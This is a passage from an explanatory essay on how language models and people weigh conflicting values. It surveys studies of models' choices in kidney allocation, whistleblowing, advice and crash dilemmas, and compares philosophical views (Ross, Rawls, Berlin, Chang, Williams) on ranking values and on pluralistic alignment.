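The researchers tested the idea by leaving out one pair at a time and predicting its outcomes from the others. They measured accuracy as the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen breach higher than a randomly chosen answer that follows the clause, where 0.5 is chance. The five models' averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Predictions were more accurate for conflicts that involved helpfulness or the user's autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. The axis may therefore represent a general contrast between protecting people and doing what the user wants, more than it represents ten separate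 values.

When the researchers also used examples from the pair they wanted to predict, they could often predict a breach before the model started to answer. Accuracy was 0.79 to 0.88 in the three Qwen models, compared with about 0.7 for a program that only counted the words in the request. Word counts are a weak baseline, but the result shows that before a model starts to answer, its activations contain information about which value it will favour.

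Che and Wu also changed the outcome by pushing one Qwen model's activations along these directions. For eight pairs of values, reversing the push changed the difference between the two values' scores by an average of 43 points, using a direction fitted without examples from that pair. The change was 59 points with a direction fitted to the pair itself and 3 points with a random direction. Strong pushes made the answers less coherent.

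The method failed for some values that appeared in few of the original pairs. Working from ten pairs, the researchers placed honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy. A developer who used those positions to make a model favour honesty over privacy would probably have pushed it towards privacy instead.

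## Do language models settle moral dilemmas as people do?

A model could follow its developer's priorities perfectly and still decide moral dilemmas differently from the people it advises. Researchers have given models cases about scarce organs, friends who break the law, everyday choices and unavoidable deaths. In some studies, people judged the same cases, but others had little or no human data, so they can't show whether people would choose differently from models.

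### Who should get the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used cases from earlier experiments with people to ask nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. Nine of the 14 cases varied a single attribute, and the other five set attributes against each other. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured patients with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with most people when only the number of dependants differed, but not when age and drinking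 differed too.

The second experiment examined how respondents combine attributes. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, which 289 people judged. People generally put age before drinking, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking before age. Some seemed to rank one attribute strictly above the others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

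Dickerson and colleagues describe people's preferences as more sensitive to context, but fixed weights can produce both patterns. Here are two invented sets of weights:

| Advantage | Age matters most | Age always decides |
|---|---|---|
| Being 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Drinking rarely | 2 | 2 |
| Never having had cancer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A 70-year-old with both of the other advantages scores 3.5 with either set of weights. A 30-year-old with neither advantage scores 3 with the first set, so the older patient gets the kidney. With the second set, the 30-year-old scores 5 and gets it instead. DeepSeek's choices could therefore reflect either strict priority for age or a large weight for a 40-year age gap. Comparing patients aged 30 and 31 would help separate these explanations, because under strict priority the 30-year-old would still get the kidney, however heavily he drank.

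The third set of cases, about which patient should receive a transplant, came from research by Boerstler and colleagues on unstable moral preferences. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted and people were divided, most models often chose the patient whom the majority had rejected, though if the split was close, they still agreed with a large share of people. Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

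### Do models hesitate?

In the first experiment, minority choices made up 17 per cent of people's answers but 0.2 to 6 per cent of a model's, depending on the model. The people's answers came from many individuals, whereas each model answered every question 60 times. One person who answered the same question 60 times would probably also keep giving the same answer. The difference therefore doesn't show that a model is more certain than an individual person, though it matters if many hospitals use the same model, as Dickerson and colleagues point out.

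The comparison is fairer in a version where respondents could choose to flip a coin, which models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose the coin most often, did so much less often than people. Models also rarely chose alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". However, Mahajan and colleagues found that some Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma when they could.

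Researchers sometimes ask a language model again when it doesn't choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then sent a follow-up message asking for a choice.

A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes a different mismatch, in which four models wrote that they felt conflicted about difficult trade-offs but then chose decisively. Feeling conflicted is compatible with choosing decisively, because a doctor with one donor kidney may feel torn between patients and must still give it to one of them. It would be more worrying if a model's choices were equally firm no matter how closely balanced the options were.

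### Reporting a friend or relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) returns to whistleblowing, with six models that include GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 1,296 prompts, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The offence has four levels of severity. For fraud, these range from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The model then answers one of three questions:

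- **Moral rightness:** is it right to report the offence?
- **Prediction:** do people report it?
- **Decision:** do you report it?

On average, models answered "yes" more than 90 per cent of the time to the first and third questions, but only about half the time to the second. On all three, they favoured reporting more for worse offences and less for closer relationships, as people did in the experiments by Waytz and colleagues. Closeness affected the models' predictions much more than their other answers. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burgling a house, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

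Someone can consistently believe that reporting is right and that many people don't do it, although the study calls this pattern an inconsistency. The pattern also has exceptions. In the answers from one of four versions of the open model OLMo, people report offences in 75 per cent of cases, but reporting is right in only 58 per cent.

The answers to "do you report it?" are hard to interpret because a language model has no brother to protect and may treat the question as another way of asking what is right. DeepSeek V3.1 gave no usable answer to 18 per cent of these prompts, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other two questions. The study attributes unusable answers mainly to technical errors, but that doesn't explain why they were so much more common for this question.

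The comparison with people is weak because the annotators and the models answered different questions. Four annotators judged whether someone should report the offence in 80 of the scenarios, while the models predicted whether people would report it. The two sets of answers correlated at about 0.88 on average. This suggests that severity and closeness influenced both in similar ways, but it can't show that the models predict people's behaviour accurately.

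The annotators also chose the moral foundations that applied to each scenario, and the researchers compared these with the moral words in the models' explanations. The two measures correlated at about 0.7 for loyalty but −0.54 for care. Similar verdicts can therefore come with different reasons, although counting words is a crude way to identify them. If a model wrote that fraud can hurt a company, the study's dictionary would count "fraud" towards fairness, "hurt" towards care and "company" towards loyalty.

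### Advice on everyday choices

People also ask models for advice about jobs, friendships and relationships. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, one for women, one for men, one about careers and one about friendship. They derived a list of values from the posts themselves:

1. GPT-4o read each dilemma, with the costs and benefits of its two options, and named the main value behind each option. For a person deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the values were fulfilment and stability.
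2. This produced 2,288 values. The researchers used a clustering program to group similar ones, first into 175 groups, then 33 and finally four.
3. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 800 of GPT-4o's labels and accepted 92 per cent.

The four final groups were exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. They closely resemble the four groups in Schwartz's circle of values.

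GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options. About 92.5 per cent of their choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options. For each group of values, the researchers calculated how often the models chose it over each of the other three, then averaged the three rates. Connection had the lowest average in every model. Growth's average was higher by 13 percentage points in GPT-4o, 16 in DeepSeek and 20 in Gemini. In the friendship forum, the gap was 32 to 35 points.

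Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with human ones, so these results don't show that models value connection less than people do. Someone who asks strangers about a friendship has often been treated badly, so the option labelled "connection" may mean staying friends with someone unkind, and many people might also advise ending the friendship.

The averages also give rare and common conflicts equal weight. Suppose connection wins 60 of 100 conflicts with security, 4 of 10 with growth and 2 of 10 with achievement. Its average winning rate is 40 per cent, so it appears to lose more often than it wins, but it won 66 of its 120 conflicts, or 55 per cent.

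Models' apparent preference for growth also depends on the dilemmas used. Creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom in Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems. In Reddit dilemmas, trying something new more often means changing jobs or moving to another city.

### Whom to save in a crash

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 scenarios like those in the Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising.

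Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then tested 75 models and settings. Most judged 10,000 scenarios, and those that used extended reasoning judged 5,000. For each of nine factors, such as age or species, Takemoto calculated how much the factor changed the probability that the model would spare a character. The overall distance between a model and people was

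D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²),

where m₁ is the effect of the first factor on the model's choices and h₁ is its effect on people's choices.

Larger models were generally closer to people. Their distance from people was proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced the distance by about 21 per cent, and halving it would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for half the variation in distance between models. Models that used extended reasoning were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

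A larger model's choices may be closer to people's without its values being more like theirs. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold. If a small model always answers "Case 1" and the order of the cases is random, age and species will have no effect on its choices, which will be far from people's. A larger model that responds to the content of the cases will be closer, even if neither model has anything like a moral preference. This difference could partly explain Takemoto's results.

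### A bias towards inaction

Doing nothing is often an option in a dilemma. Many people have an **omission bias**, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether this bias is stronger in language models than in people.

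Cheung and colleagues gave 13 moral dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The bias appeared again when the researchers reworded the dilemmas, and in everyday cases adapted from Reddit.

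Models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying on the call and the second means leaving it to help. Since the second "no" favours acting, this pattern shows a bias towards the word "no" rather than towards inaction.

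Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used a different kind of pair. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will intervene. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

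Across 218 such pairs, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models gave fewer double "no" answers in all three families that the researchers compared. In Llama 3.1, for example, the share fell from 49 per cent in the small version to 11 per cent in the large one. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was often inconsistent in the other direction, answering "yes" to both questions in 23 per cent of pairs.

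This test can't separate omission bias from a preference for saying "no", because "no" always means inaction. A third question for which inaction requires a "yes", such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help. Lee and colleagues also selected difficult cases, on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Double "no" answers averaged about 30 per cent for these cases, compared with 17 per cent for random samples from the full collection. They did not test people, so their results can't show whether models have more omission bias than humans.

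Training a model as a chatbot seems to contribute to these biases. In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version that had only learned to predict text did not. Neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but other companies train their chatbots differently.

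The instructions also affect how models answer. In Lee and colleagues' study, double "no" answers became less common on average when models had to state a general moral principle before answering, but more common when they had to give a tentative answer first and then argue against it. Perhaps a model that has already answered "no" tends to keep that answer.

### What would agreement with people prove?

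Even if a model always agreed with the majority, it might represent people poorly. Suppose 60 per cent of people would give a kidney to patient A and 40 per cent to patient B. A model that always chooses A agrees with 60 per cent of people, the highest agreement possible. But if every hospital used this model, the minority's view would never affect a decision.

If 60 per cent of people choose A and the rest choose B, a model that chose A 60 per cent of the time would reproduce the split. But it would agree with a randomly chosen person only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 per cent if it always chose A. A developer therefore has to decide whether the model should predict individual answers or reproduce the split. Even a model that reproduces the split doesn't capture the disagreement, because the people on each side may have firm reasons, while the model's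 answer changes at random.

Agreement is also weak evidence that a model weighs values as people do. The two sets of weights in the kidney example lead to the same choice for 27 of the 28 pairs, even though under one set age always decides. A researcher who left out the remaining pair would find perfect agreement. Cases where different weights lead to different choices are much more informative, and they often divide people.

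Dickerson and colleagues' work shows that predicting people's moral choices well doesn't require moral understanding. They trained language models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. The most successful model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by their attributes, reached 78 per cent with the same training data and no knowledge of patients or kidneys.

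Training also made the models choose the coin flip more often. But more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. So a model can learn roughly how often people hesitate without learning what makes them hesitate.

The result also depends on which people researchers use for comparison. Takemoto measured how far models were from a worldwide average based mostly on Western players, although Awad and colleagues found that preferences differed between groups of countries. If people in one country spare the young 90 per cent of the time and people in another 50 per cent, a model that does so 70 per cent of the time matches their average but differs from each country by 20 percentage points.

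Comparing the points at which people and models change their answers would be more informative. If the employee and a model both switched from silence to reporting at 20 false hours for a close friend and at two for a stranger, they would probably be weighing the fraud against the friendship in a similar way. They could have very different priorities and still agree that somebody should report a thousand false hours.

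## Can evidence about rankings show which value ought to win?

Even if researchers established that most people and most language models put fairness above loyalty, the employee whose friend padded his timesheet could still ask whether that ranking is right. Philosophers disagree about how to settle conflicts between values, and some deny that moral values have a fixed order.

### Weighing duties case by case

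In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) says that moral conflicts arise between **prima facie duties**. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. Ross lists duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring others. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, and he says that friendship and other relationships also create duties.

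Several of these apply to the employee. Her friend told her about the false hours in confidence, so she may have implicitly promised to keep them secret, and she may owe him gratitude for past help. Justice is a reason to report him, because he took money for work he didn't do. If her manager asks about the hours, she may have to lie to protect her friend, and Ross thinks that people implicitly promise not to lie whenever they enter a conversation.

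Ross considers some duties stricter than others, but he gives no fixed order. The duty not to injure people, for example, is generally more binding than the duty to help them. The employee can only study her situation until she forms an opinion about which duty matters most in it. Ross compares this to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody can deduce from a list of its merits and faults. She can be certain that breaking a confidence counts against reporting, but never certain that reporting is wrong, so she takes what Ross calls a "moral risk" whatever she does.

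If Ross is right, even a morally correct ranking of fairness and loyalty could not decide her case, because the answer depends on details that the ranking leaves out.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, finds this kind of view incomplete because if two people weigh principles differently and neither can give a reason for the weights, they have nothing left to discuss. He accepts that people must rely on intuition to some extent but wants them to rely on it less. He considers doing this with either a single overall principle or several principles in a fixed order.

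### One value or a fixed order

Utilitarians choose a single principle. Rawls reports that John Stuart Mill argued there must be one ultimate standard, since otherwise nothing could decide between competing ones. Henry Sidgwick, he adds, argued that only the utilitarian principle could be that standard. On this view, the employee should do whatever produces the most good. She would consider the client's money, her friend's livelihood, and how each choice affects people's trust in timesheets and in their friends. Fairness and loyalty would matter only through such effects, so she would not need separate weights for them.

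Ross objects with an example in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. A utilitarian has to favour breaking the promise, but Ross thinks most people would want a much larger gain before they broke it.

Utilitarians can reply that broken promises also damage trust. If keeping the promise adds 5 units of trust and breaking it destroys 5, the totals become 1,005 for keeping it and 996 for breaking it. Ross answers that we can raise the benefit of breaking it to 1,011 units. The totals are then 1,005 for keeping it and 1,006 for breaking it, so the utilitarian must again favour breaking the promise for a gain of one unit. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not damage general trust in promises, but Ross thinks the duty to keep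 it would remain.

These examples persuade only people who share Ross's intuition. A utilitarian could say that keeping promises is a useful habit that misleads us in artificial cases. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far to trust intuitions.

Rawls prefers a fixed order, at least for some principles of justice. In a **lexical order**, his term for strict priority, people must fully satisfy the first principle before they consider the second. He uses it to put equal liberty before the principle that governs economic inequality. But he recognises that it works only if the first principle makes limited demands. If the employee had to promote fairness as much as possible before considering loyalty, she would never get to loyalty, because there would always be more unfairness to correct. If the first principle were narrower, such as "never falsify a record yourself", she could satisfy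 it completely and then consider loyalty when deciding whether to report her friend.

Rawls concedes that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general, though it may be a good approximation in special conditions. He also intends his principles for a society's basic institutions, so they don't require the employee to put fairness before friendship.

### Loss, parity and regret

Isaiah Berlin doubted that any theory could remove such conflicts. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he argued that some of the values people pursue for their own sake can't be realised together. For example, complete liberty for the powerful destroys the weak, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He considered a perfect world in which all good things coexist incoherent as well as unattainable. In *Conflicts of values*, the philosopher Bernard Williams credits Berlin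 with showing that nobody could eliminate all conflict between values without losing something of value.

Berlin believed that people can understand and criticise the values of other cultures, and that almost all societies share a moral minimum, so he did not think values are only a matter of taste. He thought few people would now defend practices such as slavery, torture for pleasure or the demand, made during the French and Russian revolutions, that children inform on their parents. The last example suggests that loyalty can limit what a society may demand in the name of justice, though reporting a friend's false hours is far milder.

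Within these limits, Berlin recommends compromise and priorities that are "never final and absolute". The employee might tell her manager about the overpayment without naming her friend. If she can't compromise, Berlin offers less guidance, and he admits that he has no clear answer to how much of one value to give up for another.

Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) offers a different explanation of why such choices are hard. It argues that, contrary to what we usually assume, two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options **on a par**. Her main example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Suppose that neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still find that it tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet. The original pie and the sorbet were therefore not equally good,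 because if they had been, the improved pie would have been better than the sorbet.

The employee can try the same test. Suppose that neither reporting nor silence seems better to her. The company then offers an extra week's pay to anyone who loses their job after she reports them, which makes reporting slightly better than it was. If reporting still doesn't seem better than silence, the two options were not equally good.

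But the employee could also remain undecided because one option is much better and she can't tell which. Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every hard choice, because people know what tastes better to them, and then suggests that moral choices may have the same structure. This last step is the weakest for the employee's purposes, because she has no special authority over what morality requires. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that another of Chang's arguments for parity depends on the vagueness of the phrase "is comparable with".

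Chang also points out that options can be comparable without a common unit, which helps with the worry that fairness and loyalty share no scale. We can see without a unit, for example, that betraying a lifelong friend over fifteen minutes would be a poor choice. The lack of a unit therefore undermines exact weights, like the 3 and 2 in the employee's original case, more than it undermines moral comparison.

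Chang thinks it is reasonable to flip a coin between equally good options, but that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them. *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) applies this to disputes over a child's medical treatment, in which relieving suffering may conflict with supporting life or respecting the parents' rights. People in these disputes decide to care about some of these values more than others, although their reasons do not require them to. The employee could likewise commit herself to being someone who stands by her friends. Her choice would reveal a priority that she had partly created by choosing.

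In *Ethical consistency* (1965), Williams considers what remains of a moral claim after a person decides against it, comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, and a person who discovers which has no reason to regret giving it up. But a desire can persist after she decides not to act on it. Williams thinks moral claims are more like desires. His example is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Even if he had been right to do so, he would still have done something terrible to her.

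On this view, the employee may be right to report her friend and still have reason to regret it. She might owe him a warning, an explanation or help in finding another job. A ranking can't show this, because it records only which value wins. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone *should* feel regret about a reason that other reasons have defeated. The objection seems right, since feeling regret doesn't prove that a duty remains. But if the employee had promised to keep the secret, the broken promise could explain why she should feel regret, because her friend would still have relied on her word.

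### Must a good moral view be transitive?

Moral theories usually assume that "worse than" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned this. He and Stuart Rachels use cases that change in small steps, such as the following:

1. A year of torture is terrible, but two years of very slightly milder pain would be worse.
2. Four years of pain that is slightly milder still would be worse than those two years.
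3. If we continue in this way, and imagine people who live long enough, we eventually reach an enormously long life with one minor ache.
4. If "worse than" is transitive, the long life with the ache must be worse than the year of torture.

Most people find this conclusion absurd. To avoid it, they must reject one of the small steps or give up transitivity. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Chang reports that Temkin and Rachels accept the steps and suggest that "better than, all things considered" is not transitive.

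If they are right, a person whose moral judgements form a cycle may be judging correctly. Researchers who treat transitivity as a requirement of moral competence would then mark some correct answers as errors.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, argues that we could not detect such cycles even if they existed. He compares moral intuition to watching the sky for alien spaceships. If one person in a million mistakenly reports a spaceship and one in a billion really sees one, a billion observers would make about 1,000 false reports and one true report. We would learn almost nothing from them about whether spaceships exist. Moral judgements are also noisy, since they vary with culture, timing and the wording of the question, so errors would produce some cycles even if moral truth were perfectly transitive. Because most people's judgements are transitive most of the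 time, Hanson concludes that error best explains the exceptions.

Hanson's argument about random error is a good reason not to draw conclusions from scattered cycles in survey answers, but it is less convincing against Temkin's examples. Random errors should point in different directions, whereas many people make the same judgements about torture and minor pain, and keep making them after they notice the conflict. Hanson also predicts that error rates would account for the number of cycles, but gives no data to support this. His argument would be stronger if it appealed to bias instead of random error. For example, people may underestimate how bad thousands of years of pain would be because they can't imagine it. That would explain why they agree, but it would need its own evidence.

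Chang's solution keeps transitivity and rejects some of the small steps. She argues that somewhere in the series, an option is no longer better or worse than the one before it, but only on a par with it. The steps then don't imply anything about how the first option compares with the last. It is hard to say where this happens, because the steps all look alike.

Parity also affects how we should interpret forced choices. Suppose that silence is on a par both with reporting the friend and with reporting him under the more generous terms. The employee might choose ordinary reporting over silence, silence over generous reporting, and generous reporting over ordinary reporting. Her choices would form a cycle, even though her judgments about which options are better do not. If she gave up the generous terms for silence and then silence for ordinary reporting, she would end up with a worse option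 than she had at the start. She could avoid this by committing to either reporting or silence. She needs consistency to act well over time, even if her values have no complete ranking.

### Are shared judgements evidence?

Ross's view implies that psychologists' findings could matter to ethics. He calls the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people "the data of ethics", and compares them to the sense perceptions that natural science relies on. There must be a very good reason to accept a theory that contradicts them. Scientists reject some perceptions as illusions, and moral philosophers can likewise reject a conviction if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better.

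If convictions are data, whether a widely shared conviction is better data depends on whether people reached it independently. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a case correctly. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all learned their answer from the same source. People who grow up in one culture fall somewhere between these extremes, and perhaps language models that learned from much the same text do too.

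The quality of the judgements matters too. Rawls would count only **considered judgements**, which people make calmly, with confidence and with nothing to gain. He then proposes that we adjust principles and judgements to each other until they fit, a state he calls **reflective equilibrium**. Few answers in psychological experiments would count as considered judgements, since participants often answer within seconds and sometimes reverse their judgements a week later. The employee's own judgement has a different weakness, since she may fear losing a friend or her job.

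Rawls writes that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the author and the reader count, and other people's opinions serve to clear their heads. A survey could help the employee in this way. If she learned that most people would report the fraud, she might ask whether friendship had made her overlook the client. If she then changed her mind, her reason would be the client rather than the survey result.

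Even someone who trusts intuitions more than Rawls does would have trouble using the published rankings, because people's intuitions are mostly about particular acts, and average rankings of values depend heavily on which acts researchers chose. The widespread judgement that it is wrong to eat a pizza off a corpse may be evidence about that act, but it is hardly evidence that purity ought to outrank loyalty.

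### Debunking some values, or all of them

Some intuitions may deserve less trust because of where they come from. A **debunking argument** has three steps:

1. A certain process explains why people have an intuition.
2. That process would have produced the intuition whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that people have the intuition is not evidence that it is true.

Critics can apply this argument to the binding foundations. Haidt and his colleagues propose that purity evolved from disgust, and loyalty from life in small groups. Disgust would lead people to condemn some harmless acts, and loyalty would lead them to excuse their own side, whatever morality required. Respect for authority may have helped people survive under powerful leaders, including unjust ones. If the argument works, the employee should discount her feeling that reporting a friend is a betrayal and think about the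 client instead.

But the same account traces care to protecting the young and fairness to exchanging favours, and neither process had to track moral truth. An argument based only on evolutionary origins therefore undermines all the foundations or none of them.

To debunk loyalty or purity alone, a critic has to show that that value is less reliable than the others. She might point out that the disgust behind purity responds to features that seem morally irrelevant, such as a blood donor's crimes when the blood is safe. She might also argue that care has independent support, because anyone who has been in pain has a reason to think pain is bad that doesn't depend on an evolved response to other people's distress. These are serious arguments, but they rely on moral judgements about what is relevant and what is bad, which psychology alone can't supply.

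Loyalty has support besides intuition. Friends make plans and take risks because they trust each other, so a betrayal can harm someone who relied on that trust. A successful debunking argument would remove only one piece of evidence for loyalty, and would not show that loyalty has no weight.

An argument from partisan bias also applies to both sides. If conservatives endorse authority because other conservatives do, liberals may endorse care and equality because other liberals do. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the two sides disagree mainly about abstract principles, so partisan bias is a reason to distrust their general rankings more than their judgements of ordinary cases, such as a friend who falsifies their work hours.

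### Should a language model hold one ordering or several?

Developers of language models can't wait for philosophers to agree, because their models already give advice on moral conflicts and their written specifications already set some priorities. They still have to decide whether a model should apply a single order of values or accommodate several.

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues call part of this difficulty the "problem of pluralism". According to the UAB Reporter, they point out that morality varies across cultures and kinds of situation, and that no test can remove this variation. They suggest that a global initiative may be needed to develop culturally specific evaluations of moral competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar go further, arguing that reasonable people disagree too much about morality for there to be one set of correct answers to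 test models against. They would instead test whether people can steer a model towards different moral views, and whether the model reasons acceptably.

Work on **pluralistic alignment** tries to build models that serve people with different values. If the employee asked for advice, such a model could respond in at least three ways:

- It could set out the best case for reporting, for silence and for a compromise.
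- It could ask which values matter most to her and reason from those.
- It could recommend each option as often as the public would choose it.

The last approach helps predict what a population thinks, but it makes little sense for advice, because two employees with identical problems would receive opposite recommendations by chance. The other two approaches leave the decision with the person who has to live with it. This matters especially if the options are on a par, because then she has to make the commitment herself.

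Current evidence suggests that models don't treat moral views evenly. Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MoReBench*, used 150 examples to test whether models could reason within five major ethical theories. The models favoured some, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, possibly as a side effect of common training methods. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) found that models differed widely in how far their answers acknowledged several values. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic and ChatGPT 4o the least, although both are now old.

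A single ordering is practical because people can inspect it, train a model on it and check whether the model follows it. But *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, describes a drawback that it calls "moral compression". When a company turns conflicting moral views into a principle, a score or an ordered list, it also decides which disagreements can still affect the result. For example, a list that put honesty above loyalty would settle the employee's question in advance.

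Developers who accommodate several views still have to make a moral choice about which views a model should refuse to adopt. They can't settle this with a survey, since a majority may hold an unjust view. But surveys can help them pursue Rawls's practical aim of a common standard that people with different priorities could accept, because developers can't know what people would accept without asking them. The finding that most people put fairness first would then count as information about agreement, even if it were no evidence of moral truth.

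Models that act leave less room for pluralism than models that advise. A model that checks a company's timesheets must either flag the friend's hours or not, so it can't satisfy the values of the employee, her friend and the client all at once. Whoever deploys it has to decide in advance how large a discrepancy must be before the model reports it, and whether the model should ever keep a confidence.
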